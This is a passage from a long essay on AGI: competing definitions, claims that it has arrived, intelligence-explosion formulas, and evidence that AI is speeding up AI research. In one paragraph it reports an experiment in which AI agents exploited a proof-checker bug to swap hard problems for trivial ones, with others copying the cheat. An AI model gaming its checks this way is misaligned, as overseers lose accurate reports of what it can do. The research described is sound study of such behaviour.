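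Todd also found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. By that rule, the internal AGI system that OpenAI's executives expect by the end of 2026 would arrive between then and the summer of 2027. But OpenAI would be announcing AGI by its own definition, for a system that nobody outside the company could test, whereas a FrontierMath score doesn't depend on who reports it.

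## Is AGI already here, or is the term empty?

Forecasting when AGI will arrive makes sense only if it has not arrived already and the term is clear enough for people to recognise it when it does. Some researchers and company leaders say AGI is already here. Others think nobody should try to forecast its arrival because the concept is too confused, or too convenient for the people selling AI.

### The case that AGI has arrived

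In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out their reasoning, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main passages. The argument has four premises:

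1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. A fair standard demands no more of a machine than of an individual person.
4. Current models show abilities as broad and deep as those that convince us in a person.

Chen and colleagues base their argument mainly on a comparison with individual people. A surgeon has general intelligence even if she can't write software, so they reject any test that demands perfection or mastery of every field. They don't require a human-like design either. They weigh the evidence in tiers. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The expert tier requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific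 discoveries. They judged that leading models had reached the expert tier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later that year is substantial progress toward the superhuman tier, although a mathematician guided the approach.

There is more than one way to compare a machine with an individual. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If a bookkeeper called Maria can do 20 out of 100 tasks and a model can do 80, the model has four times her range. But if the model fails 6 of Maria's 20 tasks, it can do only 70% of them, which is short of "almost all", so it still can't replace her. She could also learn an unfamiliar job over six months, which is the ability Daniel is waiting for.

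Chen and colleagues answer several objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models have no picture of the world | They need only be able to say what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They have no body | People would call an alien that communicated by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when someone asked |
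| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year |
| They invent facts | People have false memories and biases too |

The answer about bodies is hard to reconcile with the definition. In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, so anyone who defines general intelligence by human tasks can't dismiss these as human-centred bias. Restricting the definition to tasks done through text and speech would fix this but narrow the claim. The chess answer is right about a fixed skill, but Chollet's point is about what happens when the rules change. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are a better answer. Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. The Oracle of Delphi example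 doesn't answer this objection, because Conner could deny that such an oracle has *general* intelligence.

### Replies from the critics

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on a reply they published in *Nature*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. They argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of such competence because developers can train for the benchmarks. They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs of people succeeded even with new photographs, but this did not show that they could reason abstractly. Similarly, in a study of news sources, models often gave the same reliability ratings as people, but they issued confident verdicts where people withheld judgment for lack of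 evidence.

The news study is the most useful part of this reply, because an editor who relies on a model needs to know when the evidence is thin. The part about mathematics has aged badly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI proofs of some problems posed by Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. The second objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is both famous and deep.

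In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models alike. Vannacci argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas we already have one for a model, since engineers built it to predict tokens. On this view, establishing AGI would take behaviour that this known mechanism can't fully explain. But no computer program could pass that test, since its code and weights always account for its output, yet Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle. Knowing how developers trained a model also doesn't explain how it solves a problem, any more than natural selection explains how a person does long division.

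The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of this objection in the Daily Nous comments. He says that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should take account of everything else we know. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop may stock convincing fakes. Maudlin also denies that a giant look-up table has any intelligence, however well it answers, whereas Legg and Hutter would accept it as intelligent. His objection is a good reason to doubt that behaviour *proves* intelligence. It matters less for forecasting employment, because a table that could do every office job would have the same effect on office workers as a mind that could.

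People who think AGI is already here often say that critics keep moving the goalposts. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the author argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's models humanlike. Some changes to the test are justified. Many people thought chess required general intelligence until Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so it made sense to stop using chess as a test. But a critic who changes the test after every success can never be proved wrong, so it helps to agree on a test in advance, as Ruth and Daniel did.

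Separating generality from level of ability resolves part of the disagreement. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general although barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. That is a fair use of "general", but it doesn't show that the models have reached the human level. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that human-level intelligence is itself a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to whether AI has it may be both yes and no.

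### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, links the claim to the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman describes AGI less exactly, as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI is now a marketing term.

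The claim that AGI is already here looks premature by the charter's definition. In Epoch AI's November results, neither Astra nor its successor met Epoch's standard for an employee on any of the staff tasks. The claim is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI executives' estimate that they were 80% of the way there. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, suggests asking whether you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. His answer, written when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, was clearly no. Some people reply that the raw intelligence is there and only the supporting software is missing. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill, and adds that AGI does not exist until someone has built that software.

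Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. That alone wouldn't rule out AGI, which only has to match people. His more serious complaint is that Astra lacks a creative spark.

Until April 2026, declaring AGI could have had large financial consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's work towards AGI in 2019, and parts of the companies' later agreement depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it. Under revised terms from October 2025, an expert panel would have to verify any declaration. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, it also had to stay within limits on computing power.

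| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Lasts until the panel verifies AGI | Lasts through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technology can do |
| Microsoft's access to models and products | Special access until AGI, with rights to later models through 2032 | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

The October terms, which OpenAI published, gave the company a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. If the revenue share were worth, hypothetically, $5 billion a year, ending it in 2027 instead of 2030 would save OpenAI $15 billion. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they made the payments "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026) reads that phrase as the end of the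 AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone.

Brockman's claim in September therefore changed none of these payments, and no panel had to check it. The old clause can't have been his motive, but its absence also meant that he risked little by making the claim.

### Are people generally intelligent?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that the search for AGI starts from the mistaken belief that human intelligence is general. They think evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world, and that we feel general only because we can't see what we are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. Some animals navigate by echoes far better than people do.

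Some critics say a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the usual ones fail. No system with finite resources could do well in every environment covered by Legg and Hutter's formula. The ten-domain profile uses an educated adult as its standard, but adults aren't truly general. The definition in OpenAI's charter would require testing an ever-growing set of tasks.

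Hassabis, with Elon Musk's support, had already objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis thinks a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about the fraction, but "general" rarely means "universal". A general store doesn't sell everything, but it sells a much wider range of goods than a shoe shop. If AGI means ability across a very wide range of tasks, a human standard is consistent with that meaning, although it may be a narrow goal for AI.

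Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. If all possible sequences are equally likely, any guess will be right half the time. But that average includes every world without a pattern. In a world where patterns usually continue, 0 is the better guess, and one method can do well on most of the problems people care about.

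They argue on practical grounds that specialised systems make better use of limited resources, so a laundry robot shouldn't also have to work out the shapes of proteins. They allow that a broad system might perform as well if it contained specialised parts. But a system that sends every job to the right specialised part is general for its users' purposes, and few employers would care how many networks it contained.

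In place of AGI, they propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns. This is close to Chollet's definition, and it fits LeCun's preference for world models.

Learning speed is worth measuring, but one still has to choose the tasks. Suppose system A learns bookkeeping in 1 day and welding in 100, while system B takes 10 days for each. B's average is 10 days and A's is 50.5, so B looks about five times faster. If one uses the geometric mean instead, both score 10 days. For an accounting firm that needs only bookkeeping, A is ten times faster. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", which determines which non-human tasks count, so SAI doesn't yet meet their own requirement that a definition be possible to assess.

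SAI is also harder to reach than most versions of AGI. A system that learned every job as well as a good employee, but no better, would not qualify as SAI. A forecaster who switched from AGI to SAI should usually give a later date, even if their views about AI had not changed.

### A bad goal, or a myth?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as something for researchers to aim at. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

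- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal.
- *Supercharging bad science*: vague concepts lead to claims that experiments can't refute.
- *Presuming value-neutrality*: a choice about which abilities matter looks like a purely technical one.
- *Goal lottery*: money, fashion or luck decides what researchers pursue.
- *Generality debt*: developers promise a flexible tool and put off deciding what it is for.
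- *Normalized exclusion*: experts in other fields, and the people a technology will affect, have little say in its goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose pursuing many specific goals and letting more people help choose them. The survey dates of 2047 and 2116 for nearly the same event are good evidence of an illusion of consensus. The evidence that AGI worsens the other problems is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples and researchers can pursue benchmark scores without any interest in AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids these problems, but they expect the cultural appeal of "intelligence" and "generality" to keep encouraging hype. For anyone who still wants one overall goal, they suggest the support and benefit of human beings, which is admirable but at least as hard to measure as AGI.

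Even if they are right, people still need forecasts. A city may decide that growth is a bad goal and still want to know how many people will live there in 2040.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender go further in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They argue that AGI is a vague promise whose definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. In their view, the promise helps those people avoid accountability, and claims about AGI are a cover for abandoning the social contract. For example, they cite Eric Schmidt's view that we needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

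People with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. In Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, company leaders did better than superforecasters and the public, so ignoring the leaders because of their stake would probably have led to worse forecasts.

Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, a claim that is hard to maintain after the mathematics and game results of 2026. Their point about accountability is much better. Nobody can ever show that "AGI will solve climate change" was wrong, because the claim includes no date, method or amount of carbon.

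### Vagueness matters more up close

A term can be vague without being empty. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to driving towards a region without sharp borders. Suppose two people are driving to the Alps. One thinks the Alps begin at the foothills, and the other thinks they begin at the first high peaks, 50 kilometres further on. When the foothills are 1,000 kilometres away, the drivers can follow the same signs and ignore the difference. When the foothills are 10 kilometres away, one driver has almost arrived, while the other has six times as far to go.

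Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes a similar argument, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud". In the early 2000s the term usefully distinguished a distant kind of AI from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. Today's systems satisfy some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others because their abilities are uneven. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

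AGI, like a mountain, has no sharp boundary, which explains how Chen and colleagues and their critics can look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions. The comparison also counts against the idea that AGI was always a myth, since mountains exist even though they have no sharp boundary.

### What is left to forecast

Toner suggests naming the milestone that would change things and saying why:

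| Milestone | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive and permanent job losses |
| AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A radical change in how people should treat it |

These milestones could be many years apart. Automated AI research might need only a data centre, while AI that needs no people would also have to run mines, factories and power stations.

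Even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived in February 2026, Ruth, Daniel and Omar would still expect the same abilities on the same dates, and Ruth and Daniel's bet would still have a winner.

AI's effects need their own forecasts. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) reports that Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider AGI a clear or actionable threshold for those effects. Instead of predicting "AGI by 2030", a forecaster could predict something a survey could settle, for example that by 2030 half of US accounting firms will let AI close a client's monthly books without a person checking the entries.

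One drawback of replacing the term "AGI" with a list of capabilities is that a developer could train a system separately for each one and still produce something that fails at the first unlisted task. Goertzel and others wanted a word for general intelligence because of this kind of narrowness. A list can partly guard against it by including a task that nobody chooses until the day of the test.

Toner would keep using "superintelligence" for now, because superintelligence is still far enough away for the term to indicate a direction. By Irving's comparison, the term will become less useful as AI gets closer to superintelligence.

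## If scaling is enough, does superintelligence follow?

If Ruth is right, scaling produces AGI in early 2031. The laboratories would still have their chips and good reason to buy more, so the same methods would presumably keep improving and eventually reach superintelligence. That could take six months or half a century. People who agree about the route to AGI still disagree about the timing of superintelligence, mostly because they disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research.

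### The human level is one point on a long scale

Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence has no special point at the human level. Human brains evolved to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and learn what they need within one lifetime. A data centre has none of these limits. Chess programs did not improve more slowly once they reached the level of the world champion.

The highest possible score on this scale belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that starts by treating every computable world as possible and giving simpler worlds more weight. It adjusts the weights after each observation and picks the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future. This rule also determines how much it experiments. Given two unlabelled levers, AIXI tries the second if what it might learn is worth more than the reward it expects from the first, and it stops experimenting once it has learned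 enough. An agent that always pulls the left lever will beat AIXI in a world where the left lever always pays, but no agent beats AIXI on the weighted average of all worlds.

No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more compute. *From AGI to ASI* concludes that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones. That seems right as a statement about what is possible. It gives no speed, however. Since brute-force approximations gain so little from extra compute, a machine could pass the human level and then take a century to get noticeably further. (Some researchers also suspect that systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones, but that is a structural objection.)

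### Ten years' work by a whole research field

*From AGI to ASI* counts a system as a superintelligence only if, in virtually all fields, it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system must also finish in perhaps a tenth of that time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they can't build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

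Bostrom's definition is much easier to meet, since it compares a machine only with the best individual brains. A system that easily beat the top specialist in every field would meet it, but might still do worse than 20,000 specialists working together. The choice of definition can therefore shift forecasts of superintelligence by years, as it does forecasts of AGI.

Ruth's calculation can also be applied to the higher bar. Work by 20,000 experts for ten years adds up to 200,000 years, or 400,000 times the half-year project that she counts as AGI. Reaching that length would take 18.6 more doublings, or nearly 11 years at seven months each, so superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2041. If the doubling time were half as long from now on, AGI would arrive around the start of 2029 and superintelligence in mid-2034.

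This calculation treats the work of a huge team as one very long task, and it extends the trend far beyond any data. It also assumes that ability keeps doubling. If each fixed gain in ability needs ten times the compute, then growing compute tenfold a year raises ability by only the same amount each year. Letting a model think for longer won't make up the difference, because current models gain less and less from extra thinking time. The 2041 date is still a useful baseline, since it is roughly when superintelligence would arrive if AGI didn't change the pace of progress. Ruth expects superintelligence sooner because she thinks AGI would change the pace.

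### Copies, speed and shared experience

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a laboratory that trained the first AGI could soon run a great many. *From AGI to ASI* cites a rough estimate that the "population" of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 copies in 2031 would become more than 15 million by 2034. Those copies would have several advantages over people, all of which increase with more compute:

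| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Models already take in several books in seconds |
| Thinking speed | Faster chips, or more of them working in parallel, shorten the time to an answer |
| Memory | A system can hold and memorise far more than a person can |
| Independence from particular hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running |
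| Exact copying | A laboratory can duplicate, pause or restore a system along with everything it has learned |
| Shared experience | Copies can pool their records, or even combine the adjustments to their weights |

If 1,000 copies each spent a month in a different company's accounts department, they would collect 83 years of experience between them. Each copy would benefit fully only if it could turn the others' records into skill, which is the kind of learning Daniel doubts. A record of decisions can also leave out the reasons for them.

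More copies of an AI are a poor substitute for faster ones when work has to happen in order. If 5% of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, 1,000 copies can finish it about 20 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies can hardly do better. Making each copy think ten times as fast speeds up those steps too, except where they involve waiting for something in the physical world.

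Groups of AI systems might also organise themselves better than people can. Companies have layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to 50,000 employees, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to all of them at once. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 101 advisers is right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

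*From AGI to ASI* leaves open how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together, but says it is hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to superintelligence. This is convincing for work that divides well, such as searching for software faults or screening possible drugs, but less so for a problem that needs one deep idea. A million people of median ability would probably not have found general relativity, however well organised. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the first AGI would already be superhuman at mathematics.

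### Good's argument

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a fast takeoff. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

AI can help build stronger AI by writing better training code, designing better chips, or producing data to train the next model, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. Groups of agents can also specialise and reinvest the effort they save. None of this guarantees an intelligence explosion, because each generation could take longer than the one before or bring a smaller improvement.

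A simple formula shows what has to be true for progress to accelerate:

growth rate of A = c × Rᵃ / Aᵇ

- A is how capable the AI is, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research.
- R is the amount of research going on.
- a is the effect of extra research. If a is 1, doubling R doubles the rate of progress. If a is 0.5, doubling R raises it by 41%.
- b is how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the same research produces half as much growth after each doubling of A.
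- c is a constant.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives:

growth rate of A = c × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ

If a is greater than b, progress speeds up as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate, and if b is greater, progress slows down. Each doubling takes 2ᵇ⁻ᵃ times as long as the previous one. Here is one case on each side, with a first doubling of 12 months in both:

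| | a = 1, b = 0.5 | a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 23 years |
| **All ten together** | **3.3 years** | **75 years** |

Both columns end with AI about a thousand times as capable by this measure. In the explosive case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is where the term "singularity" comes from. Nothing physical can do that, so the formula must fail at some point, and what matters in practice is whether it fails after two doublings or twenty.

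Computer chips provide some evidence about a and b. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Critics of the intelligence explosion often cite this estimate, and it does show that ideas get harder to find, but the formula still puts chips on the explosive side. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of research. If chips doubled every two years for 40 years, A doubled 20 times. Growth stayed constant, so 4.2 × a must equal 20 × b, and a is nearly five times b. Progress in chips didn't explode, because chips couldn't do the research themselves and people had to be hired and trained for it.

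Artificial researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. *From AGI to ASI* points out that a laboratory could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking chips away from other work. The paper estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, after 15 months the laboratory could run 18 times as many researchers on the same share of its compute as the original group used. If spending on chips stayed flat and only hardware and algorithms improved, this would take about 23 months. Nobody knows whether AI research has the same ratio of a to b as chip research did.

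### Experiments and chips

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where the labour can come from people or AI. If AI supplies all the labour and the stock of research chips stays the same, only the labour factor grows with A, so the condition for acceleration changes from a > b to 0.55 × a > b.

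In the explosive case above, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the condition still holds, but narrowly (0.55 against 0.5). Each doubling now takes 97% as long as the previous one, and ten doublings take 8.6 years instead of 3.3. If b were 0.6, each doubling would take slightly longer than the last, and ten would take 11.7 years. Whether AI progress counts as an "explosion" can therefore depend on a small difference in a number that nobody has measured well, even though that difference changes the time for ten doublings by only about three years.

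This may be too pessimistic, since better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Companies will also buy more chips, and steady growth in compute would keep progress from slowing to a halt even when b is large. But faster thinking can't cut the time needed to build a chip factory to a week.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback as if it were an epidemic. If each improvement in AI leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same size, the improvements keep multiplying. Below one, each chain of improvements dies out, but it still adds to progress. At an average of 0.5, for example, one improvement becomes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or two in total. In the paper's scenarios, the gap between AGI and superintelligence is 52.8 years with weak feedback and 0.45 years, or about five months, with strong feedback. Even weak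 feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years compared with none. These numbers depend on thresholds and feedback strengths chosen for illustration, so they are useful for seeing how sensitive the gap is to those choices, but not for predicting dates.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for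 about 80% of the current speed-up.

Much of the public case rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like. METR took no payment for the work.

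*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall rate of progress would require much more than double the research labour. Suppose better software and larger training runs each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in training runs, software has to contribute three. If research labour and experiments matter equally, tripling software progress with the same research compute takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Cotra's range for this multiplier is four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use them up faster, so she estimates that AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

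Cotra adds that this is more like every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside than like each researcher getting nine assistants. That is a very strong claim about Anthropic in 2026, and we should ask whether something simpler explains the data.

More research chips might explain a good part of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a reason to give them more compute for experiments. Under the labour and compute formula, tripling both would triple software progress, which would take a ninefold increase in labour if compute stayed fixed. Tadepalli estimates that taking this into account reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in *training* compute isn't the cause. That doesn't rule out growth in compute for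 experiments. The source of the acceleration affects forecasts, because a company can move chips from customers to researchers only until it runs out of chips to move.

A new method could also have raised the pace. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The first reasoning models came out during the earlier period that METR uses for comparison, so their effect is less of a problem for METR's estimate than it seems.

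Anthropic's statements have been more cautious than METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that July's models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

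Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold based on its own forecasts. In the filing for its share sale, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. Anthropic has incentives both to report such progress and to play it down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan, so investors would like to hear that it is working, while regulators might not.

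According to Cotra, naively extrapolating the speed-up at Anthropic, with acceleration continuing to compound, gives superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a slightly slower projection from Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

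One doubling can't justify either projection, because R jumps and progress speeds up when AI first joins human researchers, even if b is greater than a. The two cases look different only later, when the pace either keeps rising or falls back. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Still, the result surprised people who had thought hard about the question, including Ryan Greenblatt, who developed the labour and compute formula and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. For anyone who shared that expectation, the result makes a fast takeoff more likely than it seemed before.

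### The case for a slow passage

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes Good's argument in a 2024 paper. He says that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary assumption and that its supporters haven't provided the strong evidence it needs. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that intelligence may increase much more slowly than the quantities that produce it.

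The last of these objections is the hardest to answer. Ten doublings of efficiency equal about a thousand times the compute. In the Chinchilla formula, a thousandfold increase in compute removes about 70% of a model's avoidable prediction error. Nobody knows whether a similar change would take an AI system from the level of a median office worker to outperforming an entire research field. Growth in A could therefore accelerate while anything people would recognise as intelligence grows at a fairly ordinary rate.

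Supporters of a fast takeoff can reply that they don't need growth to accelerate forever. Nearly all growth in nature eventually levels off, but growth that levels off after a thousandfold increase would still be enough for most of the scenarios people worry about. Thorstad's arguments work well against a literal singularity but less well against three years of very fast growth.

Physical delays are a more definite obstacle. If a medical question needs a five-year trial, even a far more intelligent system can't answer it in six months. Taken literally, the requirement to work ten times as fast as the experts would rule out superintelligence in parts of medicine unless simulations could replace the trials. AI research is less exposed to this problem because most of its experiments run on computers, but larger models need larger and more expensive experiments. *From AGI to ASI* expects rising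 revenue from AI to cover some of the cost and better algorithms to reduce it, but leaves open whether that will be enough.

Evaluation may be the most serious bottleneck. A system that improves itself needs a way to tell whether a change helped, and people will struggle to judge work beyond their own abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are already getting harder to measure. More chips don't solve this problem, and can make it worse by giving the system more chances to find a flaw in the test.

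*From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one of them discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the bug and began to cheat too. A self-improvement loop that selected the highest scorers would have produced agents that were better at cheating. Some agents, however, pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers think these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the people in charge.

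So AI might help to check AI, and it can also write new tests. Developers could also reward open-ended results, such as real scientific discoveries, but these arrive slowly and don't show which change to the system produced them. Mathematics and programming have good automatic checks, so a self-improving system could get better much faster in those fields while its judgement about people, politics or business improved at an ordinary pace. That system would be extremely capable but would not meet a definition of superintelligence that requires superiority in virtually all fields.

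Finally, an accident, large job losses or a public backlash could lead governments to slow development by limiting research, although competition between companies and countries pushes the other way. Forecasts of superintelligence are harder to compare because some leave out this possibility. For example, Christiano's one-in-three chance of an extremely powerful superintelligence within a year applies only if nothing slows development.

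## What follows for superintelligence if new capabilities are needed?

If Daniel is right, AGI requires a working method of continual learning, which researchers might find next year or in 2045. Once they find one, progress towards superintelligence could be very fast, though many people find this view reassuring because a machine that can't learn a job seems a long way from outperforming a whole research field. Alternatively, the lack of continual learning could limit what AI can do, or AI could become superhuman at most things without it.

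### One missing design

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, gives the fullest argument for a sudden arrival in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). ("Foom" is slang for an explosively fast takeoff.) He doesn't think language models will ever become AGI, which for him means being able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects a different design, brain-like AGI, probably 5 to 25 years after 2025. Once that design looks relevant to AGI at all, he expects superintelligence within two years, and perhaps within a week. His argument has four steps:

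1. The human brain proves that a much better learning method exists. One brain design, which evolved for life on the savannah, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.
2. The method must be fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists largely of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome.
3. It will need little compute, less than a thousandth of what GPT-4's training used.
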